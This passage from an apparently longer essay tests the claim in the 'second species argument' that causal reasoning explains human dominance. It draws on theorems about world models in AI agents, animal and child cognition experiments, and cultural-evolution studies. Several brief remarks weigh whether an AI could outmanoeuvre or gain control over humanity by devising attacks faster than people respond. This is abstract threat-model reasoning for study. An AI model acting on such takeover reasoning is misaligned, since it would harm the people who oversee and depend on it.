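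If an observer knows the utility function and can see what the agent would decide under each intervention, then for almost all environments the observer can work out the causal graph, with its probabilities, for every variable that influences the utility. The reconstruction is exact when the agent is optimal. When the agent has a small regret, the errors grow in proportion to that regret, and the graph may lack weak causal links.

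The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose the nurse earns a point for each correct prediction. She knows that with probability q everyone on the ward has taken the herb, and that otherwise an accident has made recovery impossible. Each patient's chance of recovery is then 0.7 × q, so she should predict recovery only if this is above 0.5, which requires q to be above 0.714. An observer who knows nothing about the herb but sees her switch at that point can divide 0.5 by 0.714 to get 0.70, the recovery rate with the herb. If the test is repeated with nobody taking the herb, she switches at 0.909, which gives a recovery rate of 0.55. Since the two rates differ, the herb must affect recovery. Richens and Everitt repeat this procedure for each variable, working back from the utility until they have the whole graph.

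They also prove a converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find the best decision for any other utility function over the same variables without further data. So an agent that learned the model to do one job under many conditions would already have the knowledge for many other jobs. This supports the idea that linking goals to actions is a general ability, at least within one environment.

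An older result, the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, shows that there is always a best controller whose action is a fixed function of the system's state. The theorem is reputed to prove that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls, but the result is much weaker, because the function could be to do the same thing every time. Richens and Everitt offer their theorem as a more precise replacement.

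### Reaching many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. It also lets the agent's actions change the environment, which the earlier theorem did not. A *world model* here estimates how likely each next state is, given the current state and the agent's action.

They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. The agent must be competent at every goal up to some depth n, meaning its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

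Given these assumptions, an observer can estimate every transition probability P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose a lever opens a gate 70 per cent of the time, and the agent's success rate is always at least 90 per cent of the best possible (δ = 0.1). The estimate is within 7 percentage points of the truth if the agent can handle goals with up to 101 sub-goals, and within 0.7 points if it can handle up to 10,001. With a maximum of two sub-goals, the error could be as large as 68 points, which makes the estimate almost worthless.

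The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent switches goals. The observer offers the agent two goals for 100 pulls of the lever: the gate opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. A good agent pursues the more likely goal, so its actions reveal which one that is. It chooses "more than 50" when r is 50 and "at most 90" when r is 90. It switches at 70, so the lever must open the gate about 70 per cent of the time.

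Agents that only have to succeed in one step don't need such a model. They can choose the action that works most often without knowing how often it works, and Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure could recover the probabilities from these agents' choices.

The researchers also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. As the agent trained on more experience, it could handle longer goals, and the model recovered from its choices became more accurate, roughly in line with the theory. This held even though the agent failed completely at some goals of every length, which violates the theorem's assumption. The assumption may therefore be stronger than necessary, though the test environment was very small.

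An agent needs less causal knowledge under the 2025 theorem than under the 2024 one. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp and rings a bell. An agent can reach any goal that involves them without knowing whether the lamp triggers the bell or the bell triggers the lamp. It needs to know only if someone changes the wiring or removes the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

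### Accuracy, understanding and power

Both theorems tie the accuracy of an agent's model to the agent's performance, so we can't use them to determine how accurate a real agent's model is until someone measures its performance across a great many interventions or long goals. The theorems are particularly weak for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, the agent with 101 sub-goals could be off by almost half a percentage point, nearly five times the outcome's probability. It could meet the theorem's standard of competence and still act as though a rare disaster would never happen.

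*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that see only part of their environment, and its proof requires competence at a narrower set of goals. But Richens and Everitt fix the variables in advance, and Richens and colleagues fix the states, which remains an important restriction for general intelligence. Lange and Kording criticise causal graphs for fitting human thought poorly in this respect. People meet things they have never seen, make up a rough model on the spot and apply what they know about cups to bowls. Much of human ingenuity consists of noticing a variable that nobody had thought of, and the theorems do not cover this.

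*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. For example, you can protect a vase if you know that the cat knocks things off the shelf, even if you don't know the physics of how cracks spread.

The theorems show that an observer could extract the model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent understands it. An observer could also extract the model from an enormous table that listed the right action for every situation. Richens and colleagues accept that their proof does not establish that the agent uses the model to plan. When Richens and Everitt write of "understanding", they mean only that the agent has learned a causal model.

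Their results show even less about power. Neither environment contains an opponent who adapts. A tiger that changes its route after seeing a trap would violate the 2025 paper's assumption that probabilities stay fixed, and step 2 of the second species argument is about that kind of conflict. The agents also never have to acquire resources from anyone. If anything, Richens and colleagues infer from their result that power has a limit, because an agent can't be reliably good at long plans in a part of the world whose workings it has no feasible way to learn, however well it reasons.

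### Succeeding without a causal model

Many actions succeed even though nobody involved has a causal model. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in classifying agents by how they adapt. Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. Only planning depends on predicting the effects of actions that no one has tried yet.

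In the other cases, trial and error replaces prediction. Animals with thicker fur survive more cold winters, and their offspring inherit the fur. Animals and people form habits in a similar way, by repeating what has worked. Lange and Kording observe that many organisms thrive with little ability to reason about an internal model, and that *model-free* learning programs, which adjust their behaviour according to reward, can also adapt well. This is compatible with the theorem about general agents, which allows the model to be implicit and applies only to agents that can reach a wide range of distant goals. An organism with a few stable needs doesn't have to be able to do that.

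Imitation can spread a good practice in the same way. Suppose several healers see the same mix of patients and each follows a fixed rule. The one who gives everyone the herb cures 70 per cent, and the one who never gives it cures 55 per cent. If apprentices copy the healer with the best record, the herb will spread, even if none of them notices that severity matters. But a villager who copies recovered patients will avoid the herb, because most of them never took it. Imitation works here only if people compare whole rules on similar patients, which amounts to an accidental experiment.

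These methods are slow, someone has to suffer the failures, and they stop working when the consequences of an action change. MacDermott and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who waters his lawn because watering makes the grass green. If he replaces the grass with a variety that needs less water, he will water it less. A man who watered purely from habit would have behaved the same way on the old lawn, but on the new one he would carry on as before until the results gave him a reason to stop.

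Step 1 of the second species argument, that humans are dominant because they understand causes, faces the same difficulty. Effective human techniques are only weak evidence for it, because people could also have developed them through trial and copying. A stronger test is to change what an action does and see whether the agent adjusts before trying again.

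## Whether causal reasoning sets humans apart from other animals

Psychologists have run tests of this kind on rats, apes, crows and young children, often to find out whether only humans reason about causes. The question matters for step 1 because Tooby and DeVore (1987), in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution*, proposed that humans occupy a *cognitive niche*. On this view, humans live by reasoning about causes, which lets them defeat the defences that other organisms have evolved.

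### Surprise attacks

Almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that would have been better off keeping it. (Fruit is an exception, because plants benefit when animals spread their seeds.) Prey animals therefore evolve speed, armour and burrows, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve sharper weapons and livers that break down poisons better. These adaptations take many generations, and each small step towards a new form of attack must already benefit the attacker, or it won't spread.

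Humans can devise new attacks in an afternoon. Tooby and DeVore call these "surprise" attacks, because the prey's defences didn't evolve against anything like them. A planner can also include steps that bring no benefit until the last one succeeds. Flexible behaviour alone isn't enough for this, because the possible sequences of actions are endless and most are useless. As with the switch panel, trial and error works only once a causal model has narrowed the search.

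Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, cites the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how Yanomamö hunters catch armadillos. An armadillo's burrow is several feet deep, has more than one entrance and may be many yards long. The hunters look for a cloud of insects around an entrance, which shows that the burrow is in use. There they burn crust from old termite nests, because it burns slowly and gives off heavy smoke, and fan the smoke inside. Smoke soon rises from the other entrances, so the hunters can find them and seal them with dirt. Then they put their ears to the ground, listen for movement and dig.

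On one hunt they dug several holes and found nothing. One man then tied a knot in the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it to make the knot rattle. The others dug where they heard the noise and found the armadillo on the first try, dead from the smoke.

The insects are only a sign, like the tiger's paw prints, but the smoke and the sealed entrances are interventions. They work together, because smoke alone would send the animal out through another hole. A burrow is a good defence against a predator that can only dig or wait, but not against this combination. Armadillos might evolve a defence over many generations, whereas the man with the vine improved his method on the spot.

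The hypothesis therefore also explains how one species can outmanoeuvre another, so it bears on step 2 as well as step 1. In Pinker's version, humans have a tremendous advantage because they develop attacks in real time, while other organisms can respond only in evolutionary time. By the same reasoning, the advantage should be small against opponents that respond quickly. Bacteria breed fast enough to evolve resistance to a new antibiotic within years. Other people can think of a countermeasure the same day, so humans don't have this advantage over each other. An AI would have it over humanity only if it could devise and carry out new attacks much faster than people could respond.

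Tooby and DeVore cite as evidence the surge in extinctions that accompanied the spread of humans into new habitats. The extinctions fit the hypothesis, but skilled hunters who inherited their techniques without understanding them would have had the same effect.

### What the niche requires

Causal reasoning would be useful to many animals, so Tooby and DeVore ask why only one lineage came to depend on it. An animal has to be able to carry out its plans, which takes dexterous hands. Walking on two legs lets it bring materials together from different places. Living in a group makes knowledge more valuable, because relatives can use it too. A large brain uses a lot of energy, so it has to help the animal get rich food such as meat.

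Pinker lists three main features of the niche: technical know-how, cooperation among people who aren't relatives, and language with a grammar. Each makes the others more valuable. Unlike giving away a fish, teaching someone to fish leaves the hunter with what he shared. Knowledge is therefore a good basis for trading favours, because sharing it helps the receiver at little loss to the giver. The armadillo hunt depended on all three, and Pinker notes that the hunters had inherited some of their knowledge and improvised the rest.

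He also cites data on hunter-gatherers in which men eat more food than they bring home until they are 18, and bring home the most at 32. He concludes that hunting depends on knowledge acquired over a long childhood. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the knowledge comes from causal reasoning. If quick reasoning were enough, a clever 18-year-old would not need another 14 years to reach his best. Cumulative culture would also explain the long apprenticeship.

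Pinker's genetic evidence is no more specific. He predicts that many genes affecting intelligence, language or sociality will show signs of natural selection in the human lineage. One example is the gene FOXP2. Mutations in it impair speech and grammar, and the human version differs in two places from that of the great apes. These differences may be evidence of selection for speech, but they reveal little about reasoning. Behavioural experiments test more directly how humans and other animals differ.

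### Seeing and doing in rats

*Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006) tested whether rats distinguish between observing an event and causing it. The first experiment used 32 rats, and *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* (Bowers and Timberlake, 2018) describes the basic design. In the first phase, a light came on and a tone followed. In the second, the light came on and food followed. Then a lever appeared in the chamber. In one group, rats produced the tone whenever they touched the lever. Rats in the other group heard the tone at the same times, whatever they did.

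A rat that treats the light as the cause of both the tone and the food should expect food when it hears the tone, because the light has probably been on. But if the rat made the tone itself, the tone isn't evidence that the light was on. Similarly, when you press your own doorbell, the chime doesn't mean you have a visitor. Suppose the light comes on one time in ten and always brings both tone and food. Suppose also that food never comes without the light, and that the tone doesn't either unless the rat makes it. In Pearl's notation, the probability of food when the rat merely hears the tone, P(food | tone), is then 1, but the probability when the rat makes the tone, P(food | do(tone)), is 0.1.

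As this reasoning predicts, the rats that made the tone themselves checked the food trough less often. *Causal reasoning in rats* concluded that current theories of association could not explain this. According to *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats*, such theories predict the same link between tone and food whether the rat hears the tone or makes it.

Dwyer and colleagues repeated the experiment and also recorded lever presses. Rats that could make the tone pressed the lever much more, so they may just have been too busy to check the trough. Bowers and Timberlake then ran a version with 20 rats, tracking them continuously and analysing their behaviour in two-second steps instead of ten-second ones. They found the same effect, but their finer measurements contradicted both earlier explanations. They propose that motivation explains the effect. A lever is about the size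 of small prey, so a hungry rat that grabs one is already in the middle of a feeding sequence, and it will behave differently from a rat that hears the tone at some other moment.

The effect seems solid, since three research groups have found it. Bowers and Timberlake accept that the rats' behaviour matches the causal calculation, but doubt that the rats arrive at it with a mental map of causes.

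### Causes that nobody can see

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that human and nonhuman minds differ in kind, not only in degree as Darwin thought. On causation, Penn and Povinelli hold that animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as contact between a stick and a piece of food, but that only humans reason about causes nobody can perceive, such as gravity or rigidity. A person with a concept of weight can predict that the same stone will hold down a roof, sink a raft and tire whoever carries it, while an animal without the concept would have to learn each of these separately.

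Some researchers regard reasoning by analogy as the ability that other animals lack. Pinker also gives analogy a central role in human thought. For example, English speakers use the same verb for physical and social influence: Rose can force a door to open or force Sadie to go. He suggests that people could take up science and law, which were no use to their ancestors, by applying mental tools for space and force to abstract subjects. If so, analogy would help to explain why humans can reason about causes in many different subjects.

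Much of the dispute concerns the *trap-tube task*. Food lies in a clear tube with a hole in its floor, and the animal has to get the food out without letting it drop into the hole. Apes find this easier when they can pull the food instead of pushing it, or use a finger instead of a stick, and rooks can learn the task much faster than chimpanzees. Penn and Povinelli emphasise that success doesn't carry over to versions that look different but work the same way, although it should if the animals understood that unsupported things fall. However, since apes do better without the stick, an ape that loses its food may understand the trap but have trouble with the tool.

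*A skeptic's progress* describes a simpler test, in which Povinelli and Reaux let chimpanzees choose between a rigid rake, which they had used many times, and one with non-rigid arms. Over eight trials, the chimpanzees chose the useless rake as often as the good one. Povinelli and colleagues later published more than thirty experiments on whether chimpanzees understand weight, and concluded that they don't. Buckner, in *Review of Daniel J Povinelli, World without Weight*, questions whether a simple yes or no will ever settle such issues. Many human adults would also fail if understanding a cause meant having a correct concept of it. Pinker notes that people's intuitive physics resembles a medieval theory in which moving objects carry an inner push that gradually runs out.

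Some of the best evidence that other animals can reason about causes comes from New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild. In Aesop's fable, a thirsty crow raises the water in a pitcher by dropping in stones. Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding*, gave the crows six versions of this problem. The crows preferred a tube of water to a tube of sand, objects that sink to objects that float, solid objects to hollow ones, and a high water level to a low one. They failed when they had to account for the tube's width. They also failed with a U-shaped apparatus, in which a stone dropped into one tube raises the water in another that looks separate. Five-year-old children fail this last task too, but children of seven and older solve it.

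The crows' failure with the U-shaped tube may be evidence of causal reasoning. A stone in the correct tube brought the food closer, just as in the other tasks, so birds that learned only from this feedback should have found it no harder. Perhaps they failed because the apparatus seemed to violate their expectations about how water behaves. But the tubes also stood 15 centimetres apart, half the distance used in other tests, which may have led the birds to switch between them too readily.

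*New Caledonian crows reason about hidden causal agents* (Taylor, Miller and Gray, 2012) challenged Penn and Povinelli more directly. Eight crows saw a stick move threateningly from a place where a person could hide. Afterwards, they were more wary of that place if someone could still be there than if they had seen a person leave. The researchers inferred that the birds had attributed the stick's movement to a hidden agent. Critics suggested association or distraction instead. *New Caledonian crows and hidden causal agents revisited* (O'Neill, Linder and colleagues, 2021) discusses two published challenges to the study.

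Even if the inference is right, a hidden person is a cause that crows have seen on other occasions. The same is true of the light in *The conjunction fallacy in rats*, where rats that had learned to associate a sound with a light acted as if the light were on when a cover hid it. No animal, however, has ever seen gravity or weight. In a later, more sceptical review, Taylor (2020) described growing evidence that New Caledonian crows, the species he had studied, cannot reason about unobservable causal mechanisms. Penn and Povinelli's case has held up fairly well on this point, though failing a set of tests cannot prove that an animal lacks an ability.

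### Turning an observation into an action

Suppose the herder notices that a fallen branch has kept her goats from getting through a gap in a hedge, so she drags another branch into the next gap. She has never done this before or been rewarded for it. She has observed a cause and invented an action that reproduces it. In *Of babies and birds*, Taylor, Cheke and colleagues (2014) tested whether crows and two-year-old children can do the same.

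Researchers built a clear box with six holes and a platform inside that held food. If a small block fell on the platform, it turned and released the food. In observation trials, the block sat on a ledge inside the box with meat attached to it. When a crow pulled at this meat, it accidentally knocked the block onto the platform and got the food from the platform as well. In experimental trials, the block lay on the ground in front of the box, and the crow had to pick it up and drop it through the one hole above the platform.

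Five crows each had 100 trials of each type, and none ever put the block into the box. Early on, three of them picked it up and dropped it, so they were willing to handle it, but by the end they ignored it. Three other crows, which the researchers rewarded at each stage, learned to put the block in after about 112 trials on average, which shows that the movements weren't too difficult.

The children worked for a marble instead of meat and had at most 20 trials. Sixteen of the 22 succeeded, including one before seeing the block fall. The other fifteen needed about six trials on average. The researchers could analyse the choice of hole in detail for 14 of them, and nine of these used only the correct one, far more than would be expected from choosing at random among the six holes.

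Taylor and colleagues conclude that complex tool use is not enough for an animal to evolve this ability. But five crows are a small sample. If one in four New Caledonian crows could solve the problem, all five birds in a random sample would fail about 24 per cent of the time. The children also sat on a carer's lap while an adult encouraged them to get the ball, whereas the crows were wild birds caught for the study. The researchers reply that nobody told the children what to do. They excluded 15 other children, mostly because the apparatus jammed or the children reached into the holes.

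*Corvids create novel causal interventions after all*, a published response, calls the conclusion premature on methodological and theoretical grounds. Part of the disagreement concerns an experiment in which von Bayern and colleagues let crows get food by pushing down a platform with their beaks. When the platform was later out of reach, the birds dropped a stone on it. Taylor and colleagues reply that these birds had felt the platform move, while the box required learning from watching one object hit another. This distinction is reasonable, but it also narrows the difference between crows and children.

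Crows can invent actions in other settings. *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* reports that four of eight untrained birds joined short pieces into a tool long enough to reach food, and one of them built tools from three and four pieces. The paper rules out direct reinforcement as the explanation but describes the mental processes involved as still unclear.

### How children come to see causes everywhere

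The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who took part in the study of crows and toddlers, and her colleagues have argued that children develop a "causal map" of events around them. *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (2011) takes up this idea. In *Suffused with causality*, Mariel Goddu describes how this understanding widens in stages. She calls the first stage "me-causal" because infants learn what their own actions do. In their first eight to twelve weeks, they discover that kicking makes a mobile move. The second stage, "they-causal", seems to begin by three months, and by nine months infants copy a person who presses a button on a toy to make a sound. In the "it-causal" stage, from about the age of four, children treat causes as part of the world, whether or not anyone is acting.

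An experiment with a toy car shows the difference between the last two stages. Two-, three- and four-year-olds watched the car move towards a wall, and when it arrived, a pinwheel some distance away turned. All three age groups learned to look at the pinwheel as the car approached the wall. If a person had pushed the car, all three groups could also push the car themselves to make the pinwheel turn. But if the car had moved by itself, only the four-year-olds reliably did so. In that case, the younger children had learned to predict when the pinwheel would turn but not how to make it turn, which is Pearl's gap between association and intervention.

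Goddu believes that social life makes the human form of causal understanding possible. Infants see other people's movements as attempts to reach goals, so they notice which things people act on and what happens as a result. A toddler who watches her father press a light switch learns that she could press it too. Adults also name and explain causes, and they surround children with objects made for people to operate. All this draws children's attention to variables they would otherwise overlook.

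Goddu argues that other animals remain at the "me-causal" stage. A pigeon that learns to peck a lever for food will probably have to learn it again in a new setting, and it won't make the connection if the food comes after a delay. She accepts that apes may learn some causal relations by watching others. Her account fits the crows that ignored the block, but it fits the rats less well, because they learned about the light, the tone and the food without acting, and then behaved differently when they made the tone themselves. If Blaisdell and colleagues are right, a rat has at least a little "it-causal" understanding, but if Bowers and Timberlake are right, the rats' behaviour doesn't conflict with Goddu's account.

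Her evidence for the social explanation is also stronger for the second stage than for the third. Children plainly learn from what other people do, but Goddu says that nobody knows exactly what drives the move to the third stage. At around four, children also begin to understand that people can hold false beliefs and that an object can look different from another position. She suggests that these abilities and the third stage may all depend on being able to keep two ideas about the same thing in mind. Nearly every child grows up among people, so watching ordinary development can't show which parts would happen without them.

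### Kind or degree

Tooby and DeVore considered entry into the cognitive niche a matter of degree. In their view, it took several million years, and chimpanzees have causal abilities that parallel the human ones "in embryonic form". Experiments largely support this view, but the results don't rank species on a single scale. Taylor and colleagues point out that crows and jays do better than children up to age seven at choosing between sinking and floating objects, yet crows failed to operate a box that most two-year-olds could. They infer that causal understanding consists of several abilities that can evolve separately.

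Humans differ from other animals by degree in most of these abilities. The best candidate for a difference in kind is the ability to reason about unobservable causes and transfer that reasoning from one problem to another. No experiment described here clearly shows an animal doing this, but the negative results come from a few species, and often from tasks that also required other skills. A difference in range is much less doubtful, because other animals show their causal abilities in a few kinds of problem, whereas people apply theirs to many, including problems involving animals, illness and legal disputes.

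The second species argument depends on which view is correct. If humans crossed a threshold that no other animal has crossed, their history shows what happens when a species that reasons about causes meets species that don't. It doesn't show what would happen if humans met something that reasons better, because both would be past the threshold. Unless there was another threshold further up, an AI would be more like a gifted human opponent than like a human among gorillas. If the difference is one of degree, humans are simply further along than gorillas, and an AI could be further along still. This makes the history more relevant to AI, but the argument then also requires an estimate of how much control each increase in ability brings.

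Justin Gregg (2022), in *What's so great about human intelligence?*, doubts that causal reasoning is much of an advantage. A dog that hides under the bed when it sees lightning behaves the same way whether or not it knows that lightning causes thunder, and most animals get by without causal reasoning. But the dog only needs to predict the thunder. Knowing only that thunder follows lightning would not help it stop the thunder. Gregg also warns that causal reasoning has given humans weapons of mass destruction and a changing climate. These harms may show that causal reasoning is bad for the species, but they are hardly evidence that it doesn't bring power.

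A more serious difficulty for step 1 is that someone can have the ability without the power. Most of the two-year-olds passed a test of causal intervention that every untrained crow failed, yet they still depended on adults for food. They will have to spend years learning from other people before they can hunt armadillos.

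## Culture and cooperation as rival explanations of human dominance

Those years of learning are the basis of the most serious objection to step 1. Nobody reasons well enough to work out alone how to live in a desert or on sea ice. People manage it because they inherit techniques that many generations have improved. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) chose the title *The cultural niche* as a contrast to the cognitive niche. They accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but deny that this is enough to explain why humans can live almost anywhere on land.

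Some tests on young children fit their view. In 2007, Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. According to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, the children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks about the physical world, but the children did clearly better than both apes on social tasks. If so, humans start life with an advantage in dealing with people and only later gain one in dealing with objects.

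The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, however, so the study is little evidence of how adult humans compare with adult apes. The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in physical reasoning. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons took the same tests, with results largely comparable to the apes'.

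### Stranded explorers and lost kayaks

Boyd and colleagues ask the reader to imagine standing on a beach on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, in November. Winter months there average between −25 °C and −35 °C. To eat, you would have to hunt seals, which keep breathing holes open in the sea ice. You need to find holes where snow covers the ice, because otherwise the seals will hear your footsteps. You open a hole, smell it to check that a seal still uses it, and feel the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler to plan your thrust. Then you cover most of the hole with snow, tether a bit of down over the gap and wait, sometimes for hours, until the down moves. Because there are no trees, you melt ice to drink over a soapstone lamp that burns seal fat through a wick of moss.

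Sir John Franklin set out in 1845 with an experienced British crew, two ships, a large library and food for three years. The ice trapped them at King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Boyd notes in *Culture* that the Inuit have raised their children in this region for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904. He sought out the local Netsilik Inuit, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew went on to complete the Northwest Passage. *Cultural evolution* (2015) describes other explorers who could not hunt, find water or make fire in places where foragers had done so for centuries.

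Franklin's men had about two years to work out how to survive, so their deaths are good evidence that reasoning cannot quickly replace inherited technique. But Boyd and colleagues describe the Inuit groups of this region as small and the habitat as unproductive even by Arctic standards, so skilled hunters might also have struggled to feed 129 men. Amundsen, too, used goal-to-action mapping when he looked for teachers, because he knew what he lacked and who could supply it.

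The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because they already lived there. In the 1820s, an epidemic apparently killed the group's older and more knowledgeable members, and the survivors buried the dead with their possessions, as was customary. The group lost its kayaks, bows and fishing spears, and stopped building the long entrance tunnels that keep snow houses warm. People remembered the tools and still wanted kayaks, but for about 40 years nobody was clever enough to reinvent them, and the population shrank. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the same tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their numbers grew.

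### How copying adds up

Boyd and colleagues disagree with supporters of the cognitive niche, who think that once one person works something out, everyone else can benefit by copying it with little effort. They argue that in simple evolutionary models, copying alone does not make a population better off. Suppose the right technique yields 10 units of food and working it out takes effort equivalent to 3, for a net gain of 7. The first imitators avoid that effort and gain 10, so imitation spreads. But conditions change, and as imitators become more common, they increasingly copy other imitators whose technique is out of date. Imitation stops spreading once imitators have the right technique only 70 per cent of the time, because their average gain is then also 7, which leaves everyone as well off as before anyone imitated.

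Copying benefits the population only if it also helps to produce better techniques. People can use their own judgement when the evidence is clear and copy others when it isn't. They can start from a teacher's bow and improve it, instead of designing one from scratch. They can also copy whoever is most successful. If your uncle's bow shoots farther than yours, you might notice that it is thicker, tapers less and has a different plait in its sinew. By copying all three features, you get the benefit of the plait without knowing that it is the one that matters. A neighbour might then make a better bow than anyone had before, without anyone inventing anything, by combining the best bow-maker's design with the best hunter's plait.

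This depends on people comparing results. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* points out that if people mostly copied whatever was common, small improvements would never spread, however useful they were.

Joseph Henrich calls a community that learns in this way a *collective brain*. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he compares two imaginary populations. In the clever one, each person has a 1 in 10 chance of making a certain invention in a lifetime, but only one friend to learn from. In the sociable one, the chance is 1 in 1,000, but each person has ten friends. A person whose friend has the invention learns it half the time. In the clever population, the share p of people who end up with the invention is given by

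p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5p,

so p is 18 per cent. The same reasoning with ten friends gives 99.9 per cent for the sociable population, although its members are a hundred times worse at inventing.

The model assumes that somebody makes the invention. In a band of 100 sociable people, the chance that anyone makes it within a generation is only about 10 per cent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), whereas a band of 100 clever people is almost certain to have at least one inventor. Having more friends spreads an invention further, but the number and ability of the inventors determine how long everyone waits for it.

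Experiments give the idea of a collective brain some support. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, techniques are more likely to improve over laboratory "generations" in groups that are larger or only partly connected. The evidence from history is weaker. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) showed that population size matters much less in the models under a different definition of complexity, and that existing data can't settle which definition is right. *Complexity and technological evolution* (Vaesen and Houkes, 2017) argues that there isn't enough evidence to say whether technologies generally become more complex over time. I would therefore use the collective brain to explain how groups keep and spread techniques, but not to predict a group's power from its size.

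### The wheel experiment

The loss of kayaks shows that people need inherited techniques, but it doesn't show that techniques can improve without anyone understanding them. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues reported an experiment with students in Lille that tested whether they can. Each student tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible by moving a weight along each of its four spokes. The wheel goes faster if its weights are close to the hub, which makes it easier to turn, and if its centre of mass is off-centre in the right direction, which gives it a faster start. Each student had five tries and then passed their last two settings and the resulting speeds to the next person in a chain of five.

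Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last try rose from 124 metres an hour for the first student to 146 for the fifth, and the maximum was about 154. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first students in the chains scored 4.6 out of 10 on average and the last scored 4.5, so the students' understanding apparently had not improved even though the wheels had.

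A team in Lyon led by François Osiurak suspected that the test was at fault. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, students could also answer "no difference", which was always wrong. Guessing evenly among three answers gives an average score of 3.3, compared with 5 for two answers, so the extra option could have hidden some understanding. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote longer tests without that option, and found that understanding rose along with speed.

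*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, run with 90 people in Gothenburg. Test scores again had no relation to wheel speed. But the participants also wrote down theories of how the wheel worked, and those with better theories built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because it asked people who had practised building wheels to compare pictures of them. I find this persuasive, although the theories are imperfect evidence too, because each participant after the first had read the previous person's theory and could have repeated it.

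In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex took a more direct approach by removing anything that people could understand. They ran two experiments with 900 participants in total. Some participants adjusted a wheel on a screen. Others moved four sliders with the same payoffs as the wheel's weights, without knowing about the wheel. For the rest, each combination of slider positions had a random payoff, so there was no pattern to discover.

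Payoffs rose along the chains in all three groups, even when the payoffs were random. In the second experiment, the chains with random payoffs gained about 1 penny per generation, and the slider chains with a pattern earned about 4 pence more throughout. Being able to use a pattern was therefore worth roughly as much as four generations of copying. The difference in the first experiment was about 11 pence, but this is probably too high because people tended to start with symmetrical settings, which happened to pay well whenever the pattern was present. Seeing the wheel didn't help in either experiment.

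So people can improve a technique by copying it without understanding it, and they improve it faster when they do understand it. But the wheel has only 20,736 possible settings, and every try gets an immediate and accurate score. A hunter who changes his bow may not know for months whether he has improved it. As Högberg and colleagues point out, a task can't test for invention if it leaves no room for it, and nobody in these chains could replace the wheel with a sledge.

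Copying also spreads mistakes. In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues gave some participants a theory of how a wheel worked before they tried it. None of the 40 people who received no theory worked out the correct one in five tries. Of the 40 who received the correct theory, 45 per cent gave it as their own at the end. But of the 40 who received a misleading theory, 30 per cent still believed it after watching five of their own wheels roll. They had tried about as many different settings as everyone else, but mostly ones that fitted the theory.

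### What Hadza bow-makers know

The Hadza of north-central Tanzania hunt most of their meat with bows they make themselves. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes how Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood used Hadza bow-making to study technology outside the laboratory. Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow-makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps, and asked how small changes to a bow would affect the arrow's speed or the noise. They asked, for example, about a stronger pull, which makes the arrow faster, and about a larger gap between the string and the bow, which slows the arrow because the string pushes it over a shorter distance.

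The bow-makers understood some of these trade-offs but not others. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some features of the bows seemed to follow custom rather than performance. Boyd and colleagues report something similar from Fiji, where pregnant women share taboos against eating fish that are likely to be toxic but give quite different reasons for avoiding them.

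These are better cases than the wheel, because people's food and health depend on the result. They show that a community can maintain a good technique with only partial understanding, but not how much its inventors understood. *Causal Cognition, Force Dynamics and Early Hunting Technologies* argues that bow hunting requires understanding that a bent branch stores energy and can propel an arrow. The first bow-maker plausibly needed that understanding, but a boy who copies his father's bow could do without it. The bow-makers may also have practical knowledge they can't put into words, which an interview would miss.

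### Someone has to have the idea

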